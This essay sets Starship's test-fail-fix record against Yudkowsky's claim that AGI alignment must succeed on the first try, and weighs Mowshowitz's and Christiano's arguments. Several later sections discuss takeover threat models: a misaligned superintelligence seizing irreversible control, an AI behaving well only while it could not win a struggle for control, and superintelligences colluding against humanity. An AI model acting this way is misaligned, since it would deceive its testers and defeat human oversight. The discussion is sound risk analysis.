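# SpaceX's test-fail-fix rocketry and the claim that AGI must work on the first try

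## Starship's test flights and the claim they are compared with

Starship is a two-stage rocket that the American company SpaceX is building to put satellites into orbit and, later, to carry people to the Moon and Mars. It is about 120 metres tall and is the most powerful launch vehicle anyone has flown. The lower stage, or booster, has 33 engines, and the upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, has six. The company develops the rocket by flying prototypes, losing some and fixing whatever broke. The first full flight, on 20 April 2023, ended in an explosion after about four minutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, used the flight to argue that nobody is fit to build artificial general intelligence.

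SpaceX can blow up a rocket, study what went wrong and build a better one, because its engineers, its factory and the rest of the world survive the explosion. The claim is that the builders of a sufficiently powerful AI might not get a second attempt. If the system pursued the wrong goals and could take control of the world, the failure would be fatal, and nobody would be left in a position to correct it.

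Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A one-shot problem is a task whose decisive attempt nobody can repeat if it fails, however much testing came before. For example, engineers may test a planetary lander on the ground for years, but it lands only once. Yudkowsky claims that alignment is a one-shot problem. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could take irreversible control, after which no one could correct a failure of alignment. A non-critical failure is one that people survive and can learn from.

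An exploding rocket is a non-critical failure, even if it is expensive and alarming. The comparison with AI depends on what made SpaceX's failures survivable and useful, which is less obvious.

### How test-fail-fix works

Test-fail-fix means developing a machine by testing prototypes that may well fail, finding the cause of each failure and changing the next prototype. SpaceX began testing Starship with short hops. In April 2019 a test vehicle called Starhopper rose about a metre on a tether. By September 2020 two full-size prototypes of the ship had each flown to 150 metres and landed.

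The next and harder step was landing from high altitude. The ship falls belly first, steering with four flaps, and at about 500 metres relights its engines to swing upright. On 9 December 2020 the prototype SN8 climbed to 12.5 km, fell as planned and swung upright, but the manoeuvre caused a sudden loss of pressure in a methane tank. The engines lost thrust and the vehicle hit the pad too fast. Eight weeks later an engine on SN9 failed to start, and the vehicle rotated too far and struck the ground. SN10 landed in one piece in March 2021, but too hard, and exploded eight minutes later. At the end of that month SN11 broke up before landing, after a small methane leak had started a fire on one engine. SN15, which had many upgrades, landed softly on 5 May.

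SpaceX tested these five vehicles in five months, and four were destroyed, each with a different immediate cause. It could move this quickly because it built the prototypes in series. When one exploded, the next was already built or nearly so, and engineers could modify it using telemetry, the measurements a vehicle radios to the ground until it breaks up. SpaceX built the full rocket in series too. Twenty-five days after the April 2023 explosion, it asked the US communications regulator to approve a second flight and named the booster and ship that would make it.

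SpaceX can accept losing a Starship partly because the hardware is cheap and partly because it plans flights so that a failure does limited harm. No one is on board, and the rocket flies out over water with a flight termination system, explosives that rupture the tanks if it strays. For its first thirteen flights Starship stayed just short of a lasting orbit, so that a dead ship would fall back by itself within about an hour instead of circling the Earth and coming down at an unpredictable place. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026) explains that even on the fourteenth flight, the first to reach orbit, the first engine burn aimed at a path that would have ended in a safe splashdown if SpaceX had lost control. One of the six engines shut down early during that burn. Controllers checked the telemetry and judged the ship otherwise healthy before allowing the second burn, which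 took it into orbit.

So the explosions were tolerable partly because people had prepared for them. SpaceX did not always prepare well, and the first full flight is the best example.

### The flight of 20 April 2023

SpaceX had set expectations low. It said it would measure success "by how much we can learn" and that the planned milestones were not required for a successful test. Elon Musk, its chief executive, put the chance of success at 50 percent and said he would be content if the rocket got far enough from the pad before something went wrong. "Just don't blow up the launchpad," he added.

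The pad lacked the usual defences against rocket exhaust, a flame diverter (a trench or wedge that turns the blast aside) and a deluge system that floods the area with water. Musk had written in 2020 that he hoped to do without a diverter in Texas and that this "could turn out to be a mistake". SpaceX had planned to put a water-cooled steel plate under the rocket but launched without it. In February the team had fired the engines with the booster held down, a test known as a static fire, and concluded from the data that the concrete would last through one launch. The day after the flight, Musk wrote that they had "wrongly thought" so.

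The engines lit at 8:33 a.m. local time. The flight software shut down three of the 33 before liftoff, and the rocket slid sideways as it left the pad. Its exhaust broke up the concrete below, dug a crater and threw debris into the sea nearly half a mile away. At 27 seconds SpaceX lost contact with another engine after what it called "some kind of energetic event", and more engines failed as the rocket climbed. At 85 seconds the rocket lost the ability to swivel its central engines, so it could no longer steer.

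In September, SpaceX said the cause was a propellant leak at the rear of the booster. The propellant had caught fire, and the fires had cut the connection between the main flight computer and most of the engines.

The rocket reached a peak of about 39 km. The two stages should have separated a little before the three-minute mark, but the rocket was out of control by then and they did not. It tumbled and lost height. The termination system fired its explosives, which should have destroyed the vehicle at once, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds with its engines still burning. It broke up about four minutes after liftoff, at a height of 29 km. The flight had been planned to last 90 minutes and end in the Pacific near Hawaii.

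The US Fish and Wildlife Service found debris across 385 acres of SpaceX's land and a neighbouring state park, where a fire burned 3.5 acres. Grit fell on Port Isabel, a town about 6.5 miles away, and several residents reported broken windows. Laboratory tests later showed that the grit was ordinary beach sand from under the pad, in quantities too small to be a health hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had no reports of injuries or of damage to public property.

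SpaceX called the flight a success because its main aim had been to clear the pad. This was consistent with what it had said beforehand, and the heads of NASA and the European Space Agency congratulated the company. But the verdict was a little generous. The rocket got well away, but the launch wrecked much of the pad, which was the one outcome Musk had said he wanted to avoid, and SpaceX acknowledged that it had not expected the damage. It is also hard for a flight to fail a standard as loose as "how much we can learn".

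SpaceX had planned for the possibility of losing the rocket that morning, but not for two other failures: the concrete gave way, and the destruct system, in Musk's words, "took way too long to rupture the tanks". Both the concrete and the destruct system were there to keep a failure contained. The concrete had also passed a test, but that test poorly predicted how it would hold up in the launch.

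### The grounding and the second flight

The FAA grounded Starship and required a mishap investigation, the inquiry that follows a launch accident. As is usual, SpaceX led the investigation and the FAA oversaw it. The company has the telemetry and the engineers, and the regulator decides whether to accept the findings and whether the rocket may fly again.

SpaceX's final report was dated 21 August 2023, and the FAA closed the investigation on 8 September. The FAA (2023) cited multiple root causes and 63 corrective actions in its notice that day. The actions included redesigned hardware to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, extra design reviews, tighter control over design changes, and more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the destruct system. Before it could launch again, SpaceX still had to carry out every corrective action that affected public safety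 and then obtain a modified licence. The FAA kept the full report confidential, partly because of export controls, and a version became public only in May 2025, after a Bloomberg journalist requested it.

The second flight was on 18 November 2023, 212 days after the first. It is hard to tell how much of that time went to engineering and how much to regulation. SpaceX had told NASA that rebuilding the pad would take at least two months. Workers finished installing the water-cooled plate in mid-July, but the company's own accident report was not ready until five weeks later, and the licence came after that.

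The second flight is better evidence of learning than anything SpaceX said about the first. All 33 booster engines burned for their full duration, and the stages separated by a new method in which the ship lights its engines while still attached to the booster. None of the first flight's problems recurred. But other faults destroyed both stages, the booster soon after separation and the ship later in its climb. The first flight had ended too early to expose these faults.

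### The record since

| Flight | Date | Booster | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 Nov 2023 | Exploded after separation | Destroyed during ascent |
| 3 | 14 Mar 2024 | Broke up just before splashdown | Broke up on re-entry |
| 4 | 6 Jun 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 5 | 13 Oct 2024 | First catch by the launch tower | Controlled splashdown |
| 6 | 19 Nov 2024 | Diverted to a controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
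| 7 | 16 Jan 2025 | Caught | Propellant leak; exploded during ascent |
| 8 | 6 Mar 2025 | Caught | Engines failed; lost during ascent |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | First reused booster; lost before splashdown | Fuel leak; broke up on re-entry |
| None | Jun 2025 | No booster involved | Next ship exploded on the test stand |
| 10 and 11 | 26 Aug and 13 Oct 2025 | Controlled splashdowns | Controlled splashdowns |
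| 12 | 22 May 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 13 | 24 Jul 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 14 | 28 Sep 2026 | Controlled splashdown | First orbit; controlled splashdown |
| 15 | 13–14 Nov 2026 | Missed its catch and exploded | First catch of a ship, after 14 orbits |

The usual tally for the fifteen flights is ten successes and five failures, although it counts Flight 3 as a success. The order of events is more informative. By the end of 2024 the ship had made three controlled splashdowns in a row. SpaceX then introduced a redesigned ship on Flight 7 and lost the first three in flight and a fourth on the ground. Nine months passed before another ship came down under control. A similar but milder setback came in 2026, when Flight 12 introduced another new version of the rocket. Most of the engines that failed during the booster's return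 did so while starting up. Test-fail-fix improves a design, but only part of the improvement carries over when the design changes.

The FAA has also continued to require mishap investigations. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported a new inquiry five days after Flight 12, but this time SpaceX flew again within nine weeks. On that next flight, the booster made an on-target but "hard" splashdown because too few engines fired for the landing, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). SpaceX changed hardware and software, and Flight 14's booster came down gently a few miles offshore. The company had chosen not to bring boosters back to the tower until it had tested those changes, according to Spaceflight Now.

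SpaceX planned for the tower to catch both stages of Flight 15, but it caught only the ship, about 22 hours after launch. SpaceX had made three earlier booster catches, according to ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026). Malik's *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* (2026) reports that this booster's software detected a guidance problem on the way back and sent it to a fallback point offshore, where it exploded a few feet above the water. SpaceX was still looking for the cause the next day. The method is supposed to produce failures of this kind, which destroyed the booster but left the tower able to catch the ship the following afternoon.

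No further flight had taken place by 7 December 2026. On that date, Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, reported that Flight 16 could launch on 16 December at the earliest, after a ground firing of all six of the ship's engines. A launch that day would be the quickest turnaround between two Starship flights so far. NASA intends to use a version of the ship to land astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028. The explosions in the test flights were acceptable partly because no one was on board, which will no longer be true once the ship carries astronauts.

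### Harm to people outside the company

Starship's test flights have already exposed outsiders to some of the risk. When the ship exploded over the Caribbean on Flight 7, air traffic controllers ordered aircraft away from the area where they expected debris. Using flight data, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) found in *We're Too Close to the Debris* that a Delta airliner bound for Atlanta turned sharply south and that 20 other planes appeared to make sudden turns to leave or avoid the danger zone. The airspace stayed closed for 86 minutes, and dozens more flights probably changed course, although the FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption. Debris damaged none of the planes, but sudden turns are also risky. After one Starship explosion, a rerouted jet with 283 passengers ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport.

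Outsiders also supplied some of the data. For *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained the report on Flight 7 that SpaceX had sent to the FAA two weeks after the explosion. The company had counted and tracked the falling pieces using videos shot by holidaymakers, some on cruise ships, and maps of where each person had been standing. The FAA redacted the report heavily and refused to release anything that would indicate where the debris fell.

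After two ships exploded over busy airspace, SpaceX moved Flight 12's route farther south so that wreckage from a failed ship would fall into open water in the middle of the Caribbean and not onto inhabited areas. SpaceX was again using test-fail-fix, this time for the safety of people who had no part in the test.

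## Yudkowsky's tweet and Mowshowitz's defence of its argument

Soon after the explosion, while the FAA had Starship grounded, Yudkowsky posted a tweet. If the first prototype of your most powerful rocket fails to reach orbit and land safely, he wrote, you may be a great head of a rocket company, "but you're not qualified to run an AGI company". He added in brackets: "Neither is any other human. Shut it down." The addition applies the claim to everyone, though the first part alone could be read as a complaint about Musk.

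The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies and defended the argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, which he posted on 1 May 2023. The title refers to an earlier piece in which Yudkowsky used rocketry as a metaphor for alignment.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on the risks of advanced AI, agreed that Musk was not qualified to run an AGI company. He liked the rocket analogy in general but thought it failed here because Musk's plans had never depended on succeeding on the first try. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said, "The risk tradeoff in the two cases is totally different."

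Yudkowsky answered Ladish that the analogy held because Musk would have preferred to land the rocket on the first try and had not set it up to fail where it did. This is a weak answer, since almost anyone who tests a prototype would prefer it to work. The flight would measure SpaceX's ability to succeed on the first try only if the company had seriously tried to, but it had planned for losing the rocket.

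Yudkowsky explained himself better in later clarifications. He wrote that Musk could not have made the first launch go perfectly and should not have tried, because "We're not a kind of thing that can do that." He had assumed readers would find it absurd to criticise SpaceX over a test explosion. Part of the tweet was a side comment on how far a critic would have to stretch to find a valid complaint.

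Yudkowsky conceded that he had "definitely failed at this writing problem" if Graham had misread his tweet. He called this an alarming sign about himself, since a mind that could get superintelligence right the first time could probably do the same with tweets. Mowshowitz reacted much as Ladish and Graham had, even though he knew what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky still maintained that the argument was valid, despite the tweet's poor wording.

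### The intended argument

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A species able to build a superintelligence in a hurry and have it work first time would also succeed first time at much easier things, such as launching Starship.
2. Starship exploded on its first flight.
3. So humans are not such a species.

Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with aliens on distant planets who are clever enough to get superintelligence right on the first life-or-death try, even during an arms race, and whose version of Starship did not explode.

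Someone can believe that SpaceX was right to fly when it did and still treat the explosion as evidence about what people are able to do. But if SpaceX was right to fly early, the explosion partly reflects a choice about how much preparation was worth doing. Mowshowitz recognised this difficulty and asked whether the failure illustrated that people cannot solve such a problem, "or merely that we choose not to", or that they had not realised they needed to.

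### How strong the evidence is

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much depends on that choice. Suppose a species incapable of getting superintelligence right on the first try would lose its first big rocket with probability 0.95, and a capable species would lose it with probability 0.05. The explosion is then 19 times (0.95 divided by 0.05) as likely if humans are incapable as if they are capable. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 95 percent sure that humans are incapable.

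Now suppose a capable species would also fly early and accept losses, and would lose the rocket with probability 0.90. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and the same person should move from 50 percent to 51 percent. If there is an even chance that a capable species would fly early, its probability of losing the rocket is 0.475 and the ratio is 2. The argument's strength therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about how capable builders would behave, and the explosion provides no evidence about that.

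Flying early was a defensible choice for SpaceX. The day after the flight, the headline of *Why the explosion of Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket* (Whitman Cobb, 2023), an article by a space policy specialist who works for the US Air Force, described the explosion as a "very successful failure". Musk had rated failure as likely as success, and SpaceX had prepared for it, so the explosion is poor evidence that the company could not have done better.

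Several commenters on Mowshowitz's post made versions of this objection. One argued that beings who could reliably launch a Starship first time would move on to harder problems until they were sometimes failing again. The same commenter added that they might also prepare less, fly sooner and accept some risk for a larger expected gain. Another asked whether a trapeze artist who seldom falls when working without a net should therefore try a harder act. The reply was that even the trapeze artist stops practising at some point, perhaps when the chance of a fall is one in 10,000, and accepts the remaining risk. How low to push the risk depends on how bad a failure would be, and SpaceX could afford to lose a rocket.

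Yudkowsky's defenders replied that failure does some harm even when it is survivable, and that a truly capable species would succeed easily. They argued that if a little extra effort would have saved the rocket, a competent builder would have made that effort. One commenter thought that launching big rockets was trivial compared with getting superhuman AI right, so a species equal to the harder task would have plenty of ability to spare for the easier one.

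If that is correct, a capable species would rarely lose its rocket, and the ratio rises back towards 19. But the reply assumes that alignment is enormously harder than rocketry, which is most of what a sceptic disputes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in terms of cost. For anyone who already accepts that assumption, the explosion adds little evidence, because hardly anyone believed beforehand that people could reliably get a new giant rocket right on the first try.

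The wrecked launch pad is better evidence than the lost rocket because SpaceX expected to keep the pad. A capable builder might willingly risk a prototype but would be less likely to misjudge its own pad. One commenter argued that basic engineering could have prevented the damage. Mowshowitz blamed impatience, writing that SpaceX launched without the intended pad "purely because no one involved wanted to wait". His explanation leaves out the engine test that had misled the team. He also observed that SpaceX was hardly in a race with anyone, and took the episode as some additional evidence that companies will feel pressure to launch AI systems before they are fully ready and tested. The flight supports this more modest conclusion better than it supports Yudkowsky's.

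### The four premises

Mowshowitz's own case that alignment must work on the first try does not depend on Starship. He broke the claim into four premises and argued that the problem becomes much easier if any one of them is false. He wrote that even Yudkowsky would then consider it solvable.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Someone will build a first AGI capable of wiping out humanity | The danger never arises |
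| Aligning that AGI is importantly different from aligning earlier systems | Developers can learn on the earlier systems, though they must still apply the lessons and choose good goals |
| Whatever they do to align it either works or does not | A partly aligned AGI might be good enough |
| If it does not work, it is too late to recover | People can survive the failure, learn from it and try again, provided the next attempt poses the same problem |

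Mowshowitz thought there was every reason to presume that the task would change fundamentally when systems become dangerous, though he said many people hope it will not. He saw no hope that people could simply shut down a misaligned AGI, or work together and muddle through.

He gave the least argument for the premise that alignment either works or does not, saying only that he did not think being "kind of aligned" was much of a possibility. This seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. An AI could do what its developers intend in most matters but not in a few, and whether that would be fatal depends on what those few matters are.

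The conclusion needs all four premises, so doubt about any of them lowers confidence in the argument. For example, someone who thought the first premise 80 percent likely, and each later one 80 percent likely if the earlier ones were true, would be only about 41 percent confident that all four were true. That is far below Yudkowsky's confidence, but still a very high chance of facing a problem in which one failure kills everyone. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that his main warning did not require Yudkowsky's level of certainty.

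Mowshowitz also considered another way out, which he called perhaps the most hopeful. By the time alignment techniques first fail on a powerful AGI, there may already be aligned systems close enough in power to fight it. People could then survive the failure and learn from it. He noted that this would still, in a sense, mean solving alignment on the first try, because the defending systems would have had to pass their own first test. But he thought it was importantly different and perhaps easier.

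Yudkowsky took up a version of this idea three years later in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He considered the suggestion that several artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would keep one another in check. He replied that if the scheme itself goes wrong, everyone is dead and nobody gets to try again. He added that superintelligences nobody knew how to align would do better by striking a bargain among themselves, and that they would have no reason to spare the Earth as part of it.

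The point about bargaining does not apply to Mowshowitz's version, in which the defending systems are already aligned. The other point still applies, because nobody could fully test such a defence before it was needed. But that shows only that the defence might fail. How likely that is depends on how well people have aligned the defending systems and how far ahead of them the rogue AGI is.

### What a test on a weaker system can show

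Mowshowitz's main warning was about the premise that dangerous systems pose a different problem. He argued that a test on a weak system can show that an alignment technique will not work, but not that it will work on a system powerful enough to take control. Some techniques do not really work even on present systems, so their later failure should be no surprise. Others work well now but will stop working later. He thought developers would by default rely on whatever seems to work on current systems, and that there was a very good chance this would end in catastrophe.

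The asymmetry arises because the stronger system faces a different situation. An AI that could not win a struggle for control has little reason to start one, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be the same person both times, but can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

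Taken literally, though, the claim that a test cannot vindicate a technique applies to every test, including SpaceX's test of its concrete. Engineers rely on tests anyway, because a test that resembles the real conditions makes success more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee it. The other half of the claim also has exceptions. A technique that asks an AI to criticise its own plans might fail on a weak system that cannot follow the plans but work on a stronger one that can. Mowshowitz's post does not settle the practical question of how much a result on a weaker system should raise or lower confidence about a stronger one.

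The post also answers the complaint that it is unfair to demand success on the first try if no human can achieve it, using an exchange from H. Beam Piper's novel *Fuzzies and Other People*. One character takes comfort in the principle that the law cannot compel anyone to do the impossible. Another replies that the law cannot compel a blind man to pass a vision test, but it can make passing one a condition of piloting a vehicle. By the same reasoning, if people can learn to build a safe superintelligence only by trial and error, and an error would kill everyone, the law should forbid them to build one.

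The vision-test argument is stronger than the tweet, which treated Starship's explosion as failing a test that SpaceX had never tried to pass. It puts the burden of proof on the driver, who must pass before driving even if nobody has shown that the driver is blind. It leaves open what test an AI developer would have to pass. If experiments on weaker systems can never vindicate a technique, no developer could pass by experiment alone, and the requirement would amount to the ban that Yudkowsky wanted.

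### The grounding

Mowshowitz drew another lesson from the FAA's grounding of Starship. He described the federal government in terms that also fit an AGI: a far more powerful entity, with different goals and no respect for the builder's property, that may emerge when a first attempt fails and take control of the future from the builder. He could imagine officials who disliked Musk using the grounding to end the project. So SpaceX had reasons beyond the price of a rocket to get the first flight right.

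He did not expect this to happen. He pointed to Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, where users gave Starship a 73 percent chance of reaching orbit by the end of 2023. He reasoned that much of the remaining 27 percent must reflect the chance of another failed flight, so forecasters trusted the FAA to act reasonably. One passage of his post raised the possibility that SpaceX would never fly again, but a commenter pointed out that the grounding covered only Starship and that the company was still launching its other rockets.

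The FAA let Starship fly again that November, as the forecasters had expected. Fortune (2023) reported that the ship reached space. Its first orbit was still almost three years away, later than the forecasters had expected.

Later critics said the FAA had been too lenient. The law allows the government to suspend or revoke a launch licence when "necessary to protect the public health and safety". Vogell and colleagues found that neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, tried to do so after Starships exploded over busy airspace in 2025. The FAA closed its investigation of Flight 12 after about seven weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

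Mowshowitz was right that a failed test can leave others to decide a project's future. SpaceX lost control of its launch schedule for months in 2023, and a more hostile government could have kept Starship grounded for longer. But the company could regain permission to fly by finding and correcting the faults, whereas people who had lost control to a misaligned superintelligence would have no such procedure.

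## Christiano's reply and the price of succeeding first time

Paul Christiano argued in a comment under Mowshowitz's post that the tweet was wrong even if the rocket analogy is sound. For the sake of argument, he granted that deploying a powerful AI without a takeover is exactly as hard as building a rocket that has twice the thrust of any yet tested and flies correctly the first time. He also granted that any organisation able to do one of these things can do the other.

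Even then, Christiano argued, the key question is how much harder it would be to launch and land the rocket on the first try without testing any others of similar size. If first-time success raised the cost by 10 percent, he thought the difficulty would be "real but manageable". Doubling the cost would be a problem, but nowhere near doom. If the cost rose tenfold, someone would have to solve a hard political problem, presumably because no company would pay that much while its rivals did not.

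SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). Christiano's three cases would add $1.5 billion, $15 billion or $135 billion to that cost. The smallest amount is half of what SpaceX spent on Starship in 2025, and the largest is about seven times its entire revenue that year.

Christiano thought the explosion showed only that developing Starship without failures would cost at least 1 percent more, or maybe even 10 percent. A company will usually avoid a failure if avoiding it is cheap, and he saw no sign that this one had surprised SpaceX or that the company had tried hard to prevent it. The explosion therefore suggests a minimum for the extra cost of succeeding first time, but no maximum. Christiano guessed that developing Starship without any tests would add much more than 10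 percent to the cost, but he did not base that guess on the launch.

The wrecked launch pad fits this reasoning less well, since it did surprise SpaceX and probably reflects a misjudgement more than a high price.

Christiano conceded a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, that the fastest and easiest way for Musk to build a powerful AI would lead to an AI takeover. In his view, this would not make Musk unqualified to run an AGI company, but Musk would need to make sacrifices, either by giving up some of a technical lead or by working under rules, which he might help create, that forbid the fastest method. Another commenter called these alternatives obviously impossible in an arms race and doubted that suitable laws would arrive in time. Christiano replied that many industries already operate under laws against doing things the fastest or easiest way. Spaceflight is one of them, as the grounding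 of Starship showed. But a rule for AI might also have to slow down foreign competitors, which the FAA did not need to do when it regulated SpaceX.

Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was about a premise the tweet left unstated. If Yudkowsky thinks alignment is far harder than rocketry, succeeding on the first try might add 10 percent to the cost of a rocket and 1,000 percent to the cost of an AGI. The important claim would then be that alignment is so hard that a society able to solve it would never need to learn from experience on an ordinary engineering problem. He found this conceivable but would bet against it. He was not surprised that people rejected an analogy that relied on a claim most of them find outlandish.

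### What extra reliability costs

One commenter thought Christiano had badly underestimated the cost of succeeding first time. They guessed that the odds of a first-launch failure fall only logarithmically as budget and time increase, so each further improvement takes far more of both than the last. Even if the relationship were linear, cutting the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent would take ten times the budget and time, and eliminating it would take an infinite amount.

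Christiano preferred the linear relationship, in which the chance of failure is inversely proportional to effort. If 10 people can reduce the chance of failure to 10 percent, 100 people can reduce it to 1 percent and 10,000 to 0.01 percent. He compared the commenter's view to saying that reaching 0.01 percent would take a hundred million people. His figures for that view fit a rule that every tenfold cut in risk squares the number of people needed.

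| Chance of failure | People needed, inverse rule | People needed, steeper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Christiano asked for real examples of the steeper rule, and the commenter offered none. Christiano also put Starship's chance of failing on its first flight well above 90 percent, rather than at 10 percent, so the dispute was about the cost of reducing the risk from that level.

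But his own rule gives large numbers there too. Cutting the chance of failure from 90 percent to 10 percent takes nine times the effort, which is close to the case he called a hard political problem. The total cost rises less if only part of the budget goes to reliability. If that part was originally 5 percent, multiplying it by nine raises the total by only 40 percent. Reaching a 1 percent risk would raise the total to about five and a half times the original. A rocket company might accept a 10 percent risk, but even 1 percent is very high if failure would kill everyone.

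The commenter also argued that engineers can write almost faultless code when they know what they are doing, but almost never on the first try. In anything new, the commenter said, the main obstacle is human fallibility, which people overcome through feedback, however slow. The commenter expected plenty of chances to iterate on AI and thought humanity's odds would be negligible only if there were none. Christiano agreed that even a 50 percent chance of a successful first launch would require experiments, but said that having no retry is different from having no experiments.

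### Rockets that worked on their first flight

NASA has flown three very large rockets successfully on the first attempt. The Saturn V, which later took astronauts to the Moon, first flew in November 1967 with all three stages live. The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit, in April 1981. The Space Launch System (SLS), built for NASA's return to the Moon, sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in November 2022.

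These programmes had their failures on the ground. The Saturn V's main engines suffered from unstable combustion, and engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale firings to fix it, sometimes setting off small bombs inside the engine to see whether combustion would stabilise again. Ground tests also destroyed three of the rocket's upper stages before the first flight. NASA fired the Shuttle's main engines for a total of about 110,000 seconds before they flew, and released a test orbiter from the back of an airliner five times to practise landing. The first full firing of the SLS core stage, in January 2021, stopped after about a minute of a planned eight, but a second firing two months later ran to the end.

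The cost figures below are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since the mid-1960s and four- to sixfold since the later 1970s, so the two older programmes each cost much more than the SLS in real terms.

| Rocket | Time to first success | Spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | About 6 years from approval | About $6.4 billion | Development and production to 1973 |
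| Space Shuttle | 9 years from approval | About $10 billion | Development to first flight |
| SLS | 12 years from the law that ordered it | $23.8 billion | The rocket programme through 2022 |
| Starship | 7 years from first hop to first orbit | More than $15 billion | Development to May 2026 |

The SLS figure comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023). Starship's total has kept growing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company spent $3.0 billion on research and development for the rocket in 2025 and $930 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate the total would have reached about $17 billion by December. Starship now takes up most of the company's development budget, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops $15 billion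 in rush for airline-like rocketry*.

The ratio of $23.8 billion to $15 billion is weak evidence that first-time success costs about 60 percent more, a figure between Christiano's first and second cases. One reason is that the cost of the SLS depends on what is counted. SpaceNews reported that NASA originally committed to $7 billion through the first launch, which left out $2.7 billion of earlier work. NASA later put the cost of development through that launch at about $11 billion, according to CBS News. An earlier audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General had found that the agency would have spent more than $17 billion by the end of fiscal 2020, two years before the rocket flew. NASA's cost reporting covered only work tied to the first mission, and a revised plan in 2017 had removed almost $1 billion of costs from the baseline without lowering the total. Scott, testifying to Congress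 for the inspector general's office, gave $42 billion as the cost of bringing the rocket, its crew capsule and their ground systems to the pad. Starship's figure also depends on what is counted, because SpaceX reports capital spending, such as on factories and launch towers, separately from research. Its space business had $3.8 billion of capital spending in 2025, for all its rockets together.

Much of the money spent on SLS also had little to do with making sure it worked first time. Congress told NASA to build the rocket from Space Shuttle hardware, expecting this to be quicker and cheaper, and set a date of December 2016. Adapting the old engines and boosters and combining them with new systems proved much harder than expected. The NASA Office of Inspector General found about $6 billion in cost increases and more than six years of delays on the engine and booster contracts, and criticised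 NASA's management of them. A better-run programme might have achieved the same first flight for much less, but the flight might have cost more without engines and boosters that had already flown for decades.

The rockets also have different purposes. NASA throws the SLS away after each flight, and Scott estimated that each of the first four missions would cost at least $4.2 billion, including the capsule and ground systems. SpaceX has the harder goal of recovering both stages of Starship and flying them again quickly, and its spending has also gone toward learning to build the rocket in quantity. Nobody has developed the same rocket by both methods, so the price of first-time success remains unknown. Judging by these figures, a tenfold premium seems too high for a rocket, at least for a government willing to wait.

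These three rockets are little help in estimating the odds of succeeding on the first try, because they were chosen as examples only because they worked. Europe's Ariane 5 also had a long and careful development, but it destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

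SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which joins three boosters derived from the smaller Falcon 9, also succeeded on its first launch, sending a car into orbit around the Sun in 2018. By March 2026 it had flown 11 times without a failed mission, according to SpaceX. This complicates the argument behind the tweet, because the same company both failed and succeeded within five years, depending on how new the rocket was and how the company chose to test it. However, on Falcon Heavy's first flight the centre booster missed its landing platform and hit the sea, so the flight did not meet the tweet's standard of landing safely.

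A successful first flight can also hide serious faults. On the Saturn V's second flight, the rocket shook violently along its length, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. On the Shuttle's first re-entry, a flap that kept the nose at the right angle had to move about twice as far as predicted, because wind tunnels had not reproduced the push of very hot, thin air on the vehicle. After the first SLS mission, NASA found that pieces of the capsule's charred heat shield had broken away. Ground tests had missed the problem because they heated the material more severely than the flight did, which let trapped gas escape. All three vehicles had enough margin to survive faults their builders had not known about.

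### Mars Observer and Viking 1

Space probes are closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a one-shot problem, because nobody can retrieve one for repair. He used two as examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay posted on 4 May 2026. The essay's "curses" are features of a project that make mistakes more likely or harder to correct, such as novelty and the inability to reach the machine after launch.

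Mars Observer was an $813 million NASA probe that left Earth in September 1992. Eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit, it began running stored commands to pressurise its fuel tanks. It had first switched off its transmitter, as planned, and NASA never heard from it again.

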